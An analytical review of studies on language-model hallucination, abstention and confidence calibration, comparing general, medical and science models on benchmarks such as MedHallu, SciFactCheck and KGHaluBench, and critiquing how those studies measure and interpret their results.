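| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but makes fewer errors, because there are fewer questions it cannot answer. A user who wants few false statements overall should look at the number of wrong answers as well as the rate.

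If training breadth determined how often a model admits ignorance, these models should have similar rates. The published results don't show what each model was trained on, so they may not be equally broad. But Argon is fairly broad, since it accepts text, images, video and speech, and it matched GPT-6 Astra on the composite index.

A model's rate can also change without any change in its training data. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort. The effort setting changes how much the model reasons before it answers, not the breadth of its training.

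Hallucination rates have also changed between model generations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came less than a year after GPT-5 and guessed less readily on the original version of the test, with a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 81%. Its accuracy was also higher, at 63% compared with 39%. The ranking of developers has changed too. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its low hallucination rate, but by autumn 2026 Google's models had much lower rates than Anthropic's best.

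Breadth may still have some effect that these comparisons cannot isolate, but they show that other factors can move the rate by tens of points. The most likely factor is the later training in which developers reward or penalise guesses, although the firm's results don't test this directly.

### Do models that know more also guess more?

In the table, the models with more right answers also have higher hallucination rates. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. A model gets credit only for the answers it gives, so a cautious model loses credit for some questions it would have got right. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that wide knowledge makes a model less likely to admit ignorance.

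If Argon had answered all 50 questions on which it abstained or was only partly right, and had got 12 right, its accuracy would have risen from 48% to 60% and its hallucination rate from 4% to 100%. It would have looked more knowledgeable and far less honest, although it would have known the same facts.

Comparing models that know about the same amount is more informative. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, a database of about 118 million people, places, companies, artworks and other things. Each question asks for a 200-word overview of one subject, including three particular facts, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. Software compares each answer with a description of the subject and classifies the answer as aligned if the two match, hallucinated if they do not, and abstained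 if the model declined. It then checks the three facts in each aligned answer.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B are general models of nearly the same size, and each gave aligned answers to 38.8% of the questions. Llama abstained on 31.2% and hallucinated on 30.0%, while Gemma abstained on 2.5% and hallucinated on 58.7%. When they did not give an aligned answer, Llama abstained about half the time and Gemma about one time in 25.

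Robertson and colleagues conclude that the two models have equal breadth of knowledge. Llama may know somewhat more, because it scored 38.8% while attempting only 69% of the questions, and it might have got some of the others right. The software's first check also agrees with human judges only 79% of the time. Neither problem is likely to explain a twelvefold difference in abstention.

Llama was better than Gemma at declining to answer about unfamiliar names, but it was no more reliable about the people and things it did recognise. When its answer was about the right subject, 52.5% of the requested facts were wrong or missing, compared with 51.7% for Gemma. A test that counts only refusals would miss these errors.

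Abstention varies just as much among one developer's models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined 0.3% of the questions, and GPT-5 declined 10.1%. The smaller GPT-5-mini made few errors about which subject it was describing, but it declined 49.7% of the questions.

### Calibration by subject within one model

An average over subjects can hide miscalibration, as it did for LLaMA-65B on the MMLU examination. Suppose a model gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 60 of 100 law questions and 80 of 100 biology questions right. It is overconfident in law and underconfident in biology, with an ECE of 0.10 in each, but its combined ECE is zero because it gets 70% of all 200 questions right.

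Li and colleagues found this cancellation in 2024. In one of their examples, a model's ECE was 0.02 over five subjects combined but three and a half times as high in virology. Some of the variation between MMLU subjects could be due to the small number of questions in each, but they found the same problem in a larger set of language tasks.

Li and colleagues also tested confidence cut-offs, where a user accepts only answers above a certain confidence, aiming for 90% of them to be right. A single cut-off for LLaMA-65B, chosen from its results on all subjects together, met that target in only 59% of 2,000 test mixtures of subjects. They then trained a second, smaller model to predict a cut-off for each mixture from 20 sample questions without their answers. This raised the success rate to 89%, although the stricter cut-offs also rejected more right answers.

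LLaMA-65B is an old model, but the experiment shows that a general model's uneven calibration can be partly corrected without training it on a narrower set of subjects. The second model changed how the user interpreted LLaMA-65B's confidence but left its answers unchanged.

More recent models are also uneven, even within one field. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six general models 100 multiple-choice questions from each of 20 medical specialties and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100 after each answer. The table shows the averages over all specialties.

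| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE. Their ECEs differ by only 0.003, which is too small to show that Claude was better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 is a stronger example of accuracy without good calibration, since it ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident.

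Calibration varied more by specialty than by model. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that skin conditions may be better represented in training data, and that preventive medicine questions may have more debatable answers. They tested neither explanation and did not control for question difficulty. A debatable answer key could itself make a model look overconfident, since some defensible answers would be marked wrong.

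With only 100 questions per specialty and an accuracy near 90%, chance typically shifts a model's measured accuracy by about three percentage points. Small differences between specialties therefore mean little, but the gap between the best and the worst is probably too large to be noise. Each model's calibration may have varied between specialties because its training covered some better than others. The overall breadth of its training cannot explain the variation, since it was the same for every specialty.

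### Separating size from breadth

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that store what it has learned. Size is easy to confuse with breadth because developers often train larger models on more text, but a model of any size can be trained on one field or many. Models in the same family usually cover a similar range of subjects, so comparing them shows the effect of size with breadth held roughly constant.

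Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with public parameter counts, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Some of the lowest rates belong to tiny models. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, had a rate of 8% on version 1.1, the third lowest on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. A tiny model can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question.

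Robertson and colleagues' results allow a more detailed comparison. The last column of the table shows how often each model declined to answer, out of the cases where it did not give an answer about the right subject.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Declined | Hallucinated | Declined, as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 31% | 30% | 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 6% | 25% | 20% |
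| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 | 38% | 7% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 56% | 22% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 39% | 14% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 1% | 24% | 2% |

The two gpt-oss models declined almost the same share of questions, although one is six times the size of the other. Among the Llama models, the middle-sized one declined least often, but it belongs to a later release, so its training also differed. Kimi K2, by far the largest model in the table, almost never declined. Differences in training can easily outweigh any effect of size on abstention.

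The calibration of stated confidence may depend more on model size. In the medical study by Boie and colleagues, GPT-5 had an expected calibration error of 0.063, compared with 0.091 for GPT-5-mini and 0.092 for GPT-5-nano. But the two smaller models were about equally well calibrated, even though GPT-5-mini was four percentage points more accurate. Three models from one developer are too few to establish a general rule, and a model with better-calibrated confidence may still fail to decline to answer when it should.

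None of the comparisons above isolates breadth, because they all use finished models whose training differs in many ways. Uzunoglu and colleagues considered the diversity of training data in their work on scientific discovery, but did not measure calibration. Isolating breadth would require comparing models of equal size trained on wider and narrower ranges of subjects.

The wide spread among finished models also means that the broad and narrow models in such an experiment would need identical later training, because a small difference in how that training rewarded guesses could hide any effect of breadth. Researchers would then have to test both models on subjects that both had studied, requiring an answer and a confidence rating for every question in the first round and allowing abstention in the second. The first round would measure what each model knew and how well its confidence matched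 its accuracy, and the second would measure how often it guessed instead of abstaining. If the broader model guessed more often on questions that neither could answer, that would be direct evidence that breadth makes models less likely to admit ignorance.

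## Are medical models better calibrated than general ones on medicine?

Most comparisons of medical and general models measure accuracy or hallucination rather than calibration, and most use models that differ in size, age or origin. In the best-controlled comparison, the medical model was more overconfident than the general one. Less controlled comparisons have mixed results, and much of the general models' apparent advantage may come from being larger and newer.

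### A matched pair on medical vocabulary

Keng and Sun compared the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its medical version, UltraMedical, on two tests they wrote from notes in patients' health records. In the definition test, the model sees a medical term in context and chooses its definition from five candidates. For "aorta", the wrong options describe other blood vessels. In the jargon test, the model decides whether a layperson would fail to understand the term. The right answer is yes for "hydromyelia", a spinal condition, and no for "tablet".

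| Test | Questions | Llama Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 1,495 | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Deciding whether a term is jargon | 2,990 | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The general model was more accurate on both tests. The difference on definitions could be due to chance, and it almost disappeared (74.7% against 74.4%) when Keng and Sun removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant. The difference on jargon is more reliable, since it stayed between about 4 and 9 percentage points however they worded the prompt. Half the terms in that test were jargon, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 50%, only slightly less than UltraMedical.

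Keng and Sun measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, rather than from a stated percentage, and plotted accuracy against it. Instruct's accuracy stayed fairly close to its confidence. On both tests, UltraMedical was overconfident in the high-confidence groups, which contain the answers that users would be most inclined to trust. The curves show the direction of the difference more clearly than its size.

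The two models gave different answers to 565 questions in the jargon test. Instruct was right on 368 of them and UltraMedical on 197. In 367 of its 368 errors, UltraMedical labeled an ordinary term, such as "elevated" or "vaccination", as jargon. Instruct made the opposite mistake in 196 of its 197 errors, such as treating "dressings" as an everyday word in a note about wound coverings. UltraMedical was also more confident in its errors. The average margin between its scores for the two answers was 3.04, which corresponds to a probability of about 95%, compared with 1.64 for Instruct, which corresponds to about 84%.

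Some of these errors may be faults in the answer key. All the terms came from a list that medical experts had marked as hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun's software reclassified a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close to a non-medical dictionary sense. When UltraMedical labelled a reclassified term jargon, its answer matched the experts' original judgement. A faulty key would make any model that tends to answer "jargon" look overconfident. But UltraMedical was also overconfident on the definition test, which doesn't have this problem.

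Keng and Sun split each model's output into the direct contributions of 1,056 internal components to see what the medical training had changed. In the definition test, the same four components were the most accurate in both models. The training seems to have left the relevant knowledge in the same components and strengthened some others that push the output towards "jargon", although this method misses any indirect effects that components have on one another.

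Keng and Sun then used 1,200 examples to learn a new weight for each component, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. UltraMedical's score on the jargon test rose from 53.1% to 56.1% because it raised fewer false alarms, while Instruct's fell from 58.8% to 57.8%. This suggests that part of UltraMedical's bias can be reversed without retraining, but Keng and Sun measured the effect on accuracy, not calibration.

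Without a third model for comparison, this matched pair can't show whether the medical content or the training procedure caused the overconfidence. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled version, but it was not reliable enough to use.

### The same pair with a "not sure" option

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, tested whether the same two models could recognise false medical answers. They took 10,000 questions about biomedical research and had a language model write plausible false answers, preferring those that fooled at least one of three other models. Each tested model was given a question with an answer and classified the answer as hallucinated or not.

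When the models had to decide every time, 56% of the answers that UltraMedical flagged were false, compared with 86% for Instruct. But UltraMedical caught more of the false answers, about 69% against 37%, as calculated from the published scores. As in the jargon test, it flagged more answers than Instruct and was right less often when it did.

Pandit and colleagues then let the models answer "not sure". The table shows how often each model did so, and what share of the answers it flagged as false were actually false, with and without the "not sure" option.

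| Model | Answered "not sure" | Flags correct without the option | Flags correct with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical (medical) | 30.3% | 56.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | 1.8% | 86.0% | 90.4% |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 0.8% | 51.3% | 50.5% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 0.3% | 56.3% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini (general) | 1.6% | 77.2% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o (general) | 66.1% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
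| Qwen2.5-14B (general) | 72.1% | 76.5% | 82.9% |

UltraMedical abstained far more often than Instruct, but its flags became less accurate. Abstaining should have made them more accurate by removing the model's weakest judgements. UltraMedical was no better than Instruct at choosing when to abstain, so its higher abstention rate doesn't show that medical training made it more honest about its limits.

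Pandit and colleagues conclude that general models tend to abstain when they are unsure, while medical models attempt nearly every question. That is true of GPT-4o and BioMistral, but in the matched pair the medical model abstained more than the general one. The general models in the table abstained on between 2% and 72% of the questions, so the result depends largely on which general model is chosen. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM may have inherited their low abstention rates from their starting models, which the study did not include.

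The ranking reversed again when the researchers supplied the relevant medical knowledge with each question. The general model, Instruct, rose from 0.52 to 0.80 on F1, a score that combines the share of false answers caught with the share of flagged answers that are actually false. The medical model, UltraMedical, rose from 0.62 to 0.77.

### Ten models across eleven specialties

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven specialties. They had each model answer every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and treated agreement among the answers as confidence. Two of the models were medical, and the table compares them with general Llama models of the same size.

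| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B (medical) | 66.6% | 0.030 | 0.169 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (general) | 58.3% | 0.048 | 0.176 | 0.806 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 69.9% | 0.093 | 0.140 | 0.856 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (general) | 78.4% | 0.040 | 0.104 | 0.873 |

The smaller medical model was more accurate than its general counterpart and had the lowest ECE of all ten models, although its confidence was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Among the larger models, the general one was better than OpenBioLLM on every measure. Testoni and Calixto write that biomedical models "often appear overconfident", probably because of their specialised training. Their figures support this for OpenBioLLM but not for the smaller medical model.

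These comparisons are close but not exact, because both medical models derive from Llama 3 and the general ones belong to the later Llama 3.1 release. Some of OpenBioLLM's disadvantage could therefore come from its older starting model, although the smaller medical model did well despite also starting from Llama 3.

Averages hid large differences between kinds of question, as they did for the general models that Boie and colleagues tested. OpenBioLLM did well on biomedical engineering but less well on cardiology and infectious diseases, which are more central to medicine. On questions about procedures and operations, it was the most accurate of the ten models, at 71.5%, but had the worst calibration and discrimination.

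Conformal coverage gave a different ranking. Testoni and Calixto measured it for three models on the six most common specialties, with a target of 90%. OpenBioLLM's sets of answers contained the right one 90.1% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Llama-3.1-70B, too large a gap to be chance with 870 questions. OpenBioLLM returned an average of 1.40 answers per question and Llama 1.08, so the general model usually returned a single answer and left out the right one too often. By this measure, the medical model was more honest about its uncertainty, even though its ECE was more than twice as high.

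DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general model trained to reason before answering, did better than both, with 93.8% coverage from lists averaging 1.18 answers. Medical training was not the only way to reach the target, and OpenBioLLM needed longer lists to reach it.

### Seven general models against four medical ones

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2025) reports a less controlled comparison of seven general models and four medical ones. The median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones.

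The difference is very unlikely to be chance. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026), a review that relies heavily on this result, reports a test statistic of U = 27 (p = 0.012). Seven general and four medical models make 28 possible pairings, and U = 27 means the general model scored higher in 27 of them.

But a significance test can't show why the general models did better. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's largest models at the time, which gave hallucination-free responses 87.6% of the time. The medical models included MedGemma, a much smaller family from the same company. A larger model usually contains more knowledge, so there are fewer questions on which it lacks the facts and fabricates them.

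Model age is another confound. An earlier version of the study compared models such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking with Meditron and Med-Alpaca, which date from 2023. Kim and colleagues noted there that recent models started with high resistance to hallucination, while older ones, including the medical models, often started low. Meditron was built on Llama 2, so comparing it with o3-mini mostly shows how far language models had advanced in about two years.

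A fair test of medical training would have compared each of the four medical models with the model it was trained from. The result still shows someone choosing between these eleven products that a medical label does not guarantee fewer hallucinations. It is not direct evidence about calibration, because Kim and colleagues count any misleading medical content as a hallucination, whether the model sounded certain or doubtful.

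### Medical images

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, tested ten of them on 1,000 questions about CT and MRI scans, chest X-rays, heart traces and tissue slides. A quarter of the questions are straightforward. The rest contain a trap: an image of the wrong kind, a false assumption hidden in the question, or an openly stated false claim. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

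| Model | Straight-forward | Wrong image | False assumption | False claim | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (general) | 42.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (general) | 64.8 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 19.6 | 64.2 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 51.2 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 51.2 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 21.2 | 57.1 |
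| Qwen2-VL-7B (general) | 55.6 | 80.8 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 40.0 |

Cao and Peng compare LLaVA-Med with LLaVA-1.5, and MedGemma-4B with Qwen3-VL-4B. They conclude that general models do better at the same size and warn of "an illusion of progress" from medical fine-tuning. However, neither pair isolates the effect of that fine-tuning. Google built MedGemma on its own Gemma models, while Qwen3-VL comes from Alibaba. LLaVA-Med is related to LLaVA-1.5 but was not built from it.

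A change of model generation or size can produce a gap almost as large as the one Cao and Peng found between medical and general models. In their results, Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model, beat MedGemma-4B by 37 points overall. But the general Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.9%, 33 points more than Qwen2-VL-7B, its predecessor of nearly the same size, and MedGemma gained 30 points between its 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions.

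MedGemma-4B trailed Qwen3-VL-4B by 14 points on straightforward questions but by 72 points on questions that contained a false assumption. It almost always went along with the assumption, which is a serious fault in a system that doctors might ask about a suspected disease. MedGemma-27B mostly avoided this error, so medical training does not make it inevitable.

*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured confidence, which Cao and Peng did not, in a medical version of LLaVA-1.5 and a general model, Molmo-7B. Averaged over three sets of questions about medical images, the medical model had an ECE of 0.443 and Molmo 0.277. The medical model's AUROC was 0.495, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper suggests that medical fine-tuning may damage calibration, but Molmo is an unrelated model, so the comparison doesn't establish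 how well calibrated LLaVA was before the fine-tuning.

General models are not well calibrated on medical images either. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*. All eight were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.20 to 0.34 when the researchers measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers, and the larger models were no better calibrated than the smaller ones. When models of 7 to 8 billion parameters stated their confidence as a number, their average ECE was 0.24 on questions with a fixed set of answers and 0.42 on open questions. The difference between the two question formats, 0.18, is about as large as the gap between Molmo and the medical LLaVA.

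### Do general models win because they are better calibrated?

Alshahrani and Behzad offer an explanation for why the general models did better in Kim and colleagues' study. They argue that fine-tuning on a narrow set of clinical data gives a model strong priors, which can override the evidence when an image is ambiguous or unusual. They write that general models "maintain better uncertainty calibration" because their training is more varied, and therefore confabulate less.

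The review did not measure calibration. Its own ranking of 14 models combines eight tests of accuracy and hallucination, none of which compares confidence with accuracy, and many of the scores are estimates. The review also reports the p-value of its main comparison inconsistently, as 0.012 in one place and below 0.001 in another.

Alshahrani and Behzad argue that greater medical knowledge doesn't explain why the general models hallucinated less. On medical examination questions, the medical models scored 88.7% and the general ones 85.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. If both groups knew about the same amount of medicine, something else must explain the gap in hallucinations. It could be calibration, but it could also be better reasoning or more practice in later training at challenging false premises.

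One part of the explanation is that medical fine-tuning makes calibration worse. Keng and Sun's curves support this for one matched pair, but the low ECE of Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B suggests that this doesn't always happen.

The second part is that better calibration leads to fewer hallucinations, and Qwen3-VL-8B is a clear counterexample. It had the highest score of the ten models in Cao and Peng's test of misleading questions, but also the highest ECE of the eight models in the study by Byun and colleagues, with an average confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 61%. Although the two studies used different questions, they show that a general model can be good at recognizing misleading questions and still be badly overconfident.

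Good calibration also wouldn't be enough to prevent false statements, since it reduces them only if the model or its user acts on low confidence. Testing the review's explanation would require checking whether the medical models that lost the most calibration were also the ones that began to hallucinate more. None of these studies measured both calibration and hallucination in several matched pairs, which would be needed to check this.

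### Medical training that improved calibration

Some medical training improves calibration, if the developer makes accurate confidence part of the goal. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained MedGemma-4B this way. Before this extra training, the model was overconfident, with an average ECE of 0.416 across three sets of questions about medical images. They did not test the Gemma model it came from, so the cause of the overconfidence is unclear.

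In their method, the model answers each training question ten times, and the share of right answers becomes its target confidence. Three right answers out of ten, for example, give a target of 30%. The researchers repeat this with a black image in place of the scan, and with different wrong options, so that the model learns to lower its confidence when it is guessing instead of using the image. Two further terms in the training objective discourage extreme confidence and keep the model's answers close to its original ones.

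Senoglu and colleagues trained the model on OmniMedVQA and tested it on that dataset and two others. The table shows each measure before and after training.

| Question set | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.219 → 0.111 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.445 → 0.243 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.617 → 0.257 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

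The average ECE fell from 0.416 to 0.155. On OmniMedVQA, the ECE rose slightly, but accuracy rose by ten points and the model became far better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, the model only became less confident overall. It answered about 23% of those questions correctly, and its confidence was still almost useless for predicting which ones.

The method also reduced calibration error by a similar amount in Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model, so the benefit came from the training target and did not depend on starting with a medical model. Basu, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models*, got a comparable result without changing the models. They trained only a small set of prompts, with a penalty for miscalibration. Calibration improved consistently in four medical models on five sets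 of images, without a large loss of accuracy.

Researchers can also correct confidence scores after the model has answered. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve relating a model's raw confidence to its accuracy on a set of questions with known answers. For general models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answers, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. But Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so a wrong answer ranked above a right one stays above it.

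## Are science models more careful about what they claim?

Further training on scientific text has not made language models noticeably more careful. In the largest comparison, science models gave fewer valid references than the general models they came from. The same study's main finding, that science models sound more certain while being less confident internally, holds clearly in only two of its seven matched pairs.

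### How SciFactCheck works

Abu Ahmad and colleagues built SciFactCheck, a test of 2,500 concepts such as silver nanoparticles, hate speech and deconstruction. It draws 500 from each of five areas: engineering, the life sciences, the physical sciences and mathematics, the social sciences, and the arts and humanities. Most of the concepts come from review articles with more than 100 citations, and the humanities concepts come from an encyclopedia of philosophy. For each concept, a model writes a 200-word paragraph and then lists references to support it. The prompt contains no source text.

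Seven of the 18 models are science models, each paired with the model it was built from. Their developers used different methods. S1-Base was further pretrained on 170 million scientific documents, SciTulu was trained on about 70,000 science instructions with worked answers along with general ones, and OpenScholar combines fine-tuning with document search.

Software scored the responses on four main measures:

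- **Factual support:** the share of a paragraph's claims that the original review article supports, with a penalty for very short answers.
- **Assertive wording:** how certain each sentence sounds, on a scale from 1 to 6.
- **Internal confidence:** the average log-probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Values closer to zero mean higher confidence.
- **Citation validity:** a score based on how many references match a real publication in CrossRef, a register of scholarly works.

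### The headline and the seven pairs

The main finding comes from comparing all the science models with all the general ones. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches models the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. The table lists the averages for each pair, with the starting model first.

| Starting model → science model | Factual support | Wording | Internal confidence | Citation validity |
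|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-7B → SciTulu-7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 4.765 → 4.821 | −0.166 → −0.228 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM-7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 4.782 → 4.747 | −0.116 → −0.173 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → OpenScholar-8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 4.787 → 4.793 | −0.360 → −0.374 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| Qwen3-8B → S1-Base-8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 4.850 → 4.912 | −0.097 → −0.141 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
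| Qwen2.5-14B → SciLitLLM-14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 4.807 → 4.791 | −0.114 → −0.105 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
| Qwen3-32B → S1-Base-32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 4.833 → 4.853 | −0.149 → −0.108 | 0.373 → 0.231 |
| Tulu-2-70B → SciTulu-70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 4.793 → 4.802 | −0.205 → −0.169 | 0.300 → 0.177 |

Internal confidence fell in the four smaller pairs and rose in the three larger ones. Size may not be the only reason for this difference, because the researchers ran the larger models with different software. Wording became less assertive in both SciLitLLM pairs and did not change significantly in OpenScholar. Only SciTulu-7B and S1-Base-8B clearly showed lower internal confidence with more assertive wording. In S1-Base-32B and SciTulu-70B, internal confidence and assertiveness both rose.

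The group comparison also included two Llama 2 chat models that had no science version, and both gave their text unusually high probabilities. Averaged over models, the gap in internal confidence between the general and science groups is 0.032 with these two models and 0.013 without them, so these unmatched models account for more than half of the gap.

The largest change in wording, in S1-Base-8B, is about 0.06 points on the six-point scale, which few readers would notice. The prompt for every model also called for only factual scientific claims, which left little reason to hedge.

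Wording was unrelated to accuracy, which may matter more to users because they could not have used the tone of these paragraphs to decide which claims to check. Across 15,000 responses from six models, the wording score had almost no correlation with any other measure. It also stayed about the same in all five areas, although factual support was lower in the social sciences and humanities.

### Why token probability is not calibration

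A model's average token log probability does not measure whether its text is correct, so it cannot show calibration on its own. Qwen3-8B's average of −0.097 means that it gave each token a typical probability of about 91%, not that it expected 91% of its claims to be right. In the sentence "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928", a model could be almost certain of every word except the year, and the average would hide its doubt about a detail the reader might need to check.

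Average internal confidence per token also differs between models for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Llama-2-7B-chat had the highest average of the models tested, at about 92%, but a factual support score of 0.614. Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 70% and scored higher, at 0.650.

Lower internal confidence after fine-tuning is not necessarily a fault, because a well-calibrated model should become less confident when it becomes less accurate. S1-Base-8B's factual support fell along with its internal confidence. To tell whether its confidence fell by the right amount, we would need to compare a confidence score for each claim with whether the claim was true.

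*Auto-Fill* (2026) describes a system that does this kind of matching. It fills in missing table values using three specialist models, each with a different kind of confidence score. A raw score of 0.8 from one model could mean something quite different from 0.8 from another, so before comparing scores, the developers fit each model's scores to right and wrong answers on a separate set of examples.

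Internal and stated confidence can also diverge without scientific training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured both in four models. After the researchers fitted token probabilities to outcomes, the resulting confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.03 to 0.11, compared with 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence. Each signal also helped predict when a model would abstain, even after accounting for the other. Stated percentages differ from assertive prose, but the result suggests that a gap between a model's internal signals and its words is not unique to science models.

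### Invented citations and abstentions

Citation validity fell in all seven pairs, the most consistent result in SciFactCheck. This result also comes from the most reliable measure, since the software agreed with a manual check on 90% of 115 references. The factual support measure agreed with human judges on only 61% of claims, hardly better than chance after adjusting for how common each label was.

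However, the citation score penalises caution as well as invention. If a model gives n references and v of them are real, its score for that prompt is

$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P=\frac{v}{n}, \qquad R=\min\left(\frac{v}{5},\,1\right)$$

A model that gives ten references, five of them invented, scores higher (0.67) than a model that gives two, both real (0.57).

Several science models gave far fewer references than their starting models. SciTulu-70B averaged 2.1 per prompt, against 5.1 for Tulu-2-70B, and S1-Base-8B averaged 5.9, against 12.5 for Qwen3-8B. Some of the fall in their scores may come from citing less. Citing less is a less likely explanation for SciLitLLM-14B, which gave almost as many references as its starting model (5.5 against 5.7) and still scored lower.

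Some science models also abstained more often than their starting models when asked for references. S1-Base-32B abstained on 304 of 2,500 prompts, compared with 3 for its starting model, and SciLitLLM-7B abstained on 230, compared with 1. Abstentions rose in five of the seven pairs, stayed the same in one, and fell in the other, from 1,223 for Tulu-2-7B to 91 for SciTulu-7B. These counts include responses in which the software found no references, so not all of them were admissions of ignorance. Still, a model that cannot recall a real reference should decline to give one, and the increases are the best sign of greater caution in the results. No model abstained on more than six prompts when writing the paragraphs.

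The paper's abstract says science models show "degraded factual reliability across all hallucination types and scientific domains", but its conclusion says only that scientific fine-tuning does not improve factual reliability overall. The milder claim fits the pairs better, since neither SciTulu model lost any meaningful factual support. OpenScholar did better than its starting model (0.629 against 0.604) on a separate measure that checked claims against web pages. The researchers did not control for differences in training method or data, so the results describe seven particular science models and do not isolate the effect of scientific content.

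### Models pretrained on one field

All seven science models had broad early training. Luo, Sun and Love (2024) tested narrower training in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. Some versions started from scratch, so they had never seen any other kind of text.

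The researchers tested whether the models could predict the results of new studies. They used 200 abstracts published in 2023, a year after the training papers ended. For each one, neuroscientists had written an altered version with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". The model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model:

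$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here t is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the earlier ones. Perplexity is another form of the average token log-probability from SciFactCheck. It is more informative here because the right answer is known and the two versions are nearly identical, so the effects of style and grammar largely cancel out.

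Luo and colleagues trained the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on neuroscience papers, using a tokenizer suited to the field. It chose correctly 63% of the time. A general GPT-2 of the same size, fine-tuned on the same papers, scored 63.5%, and human experts scored 63.4%.

Luo and colleagues used the difference in perplexity between the two versions of each case as a measure of the model's confidence. They ranked the 200 cases by this difference, divided them into 20 groups and found that accuracy rose with confidence. The relationship was weak in the smallest model and much stronger in the models with 355 million and 774 million parameters.

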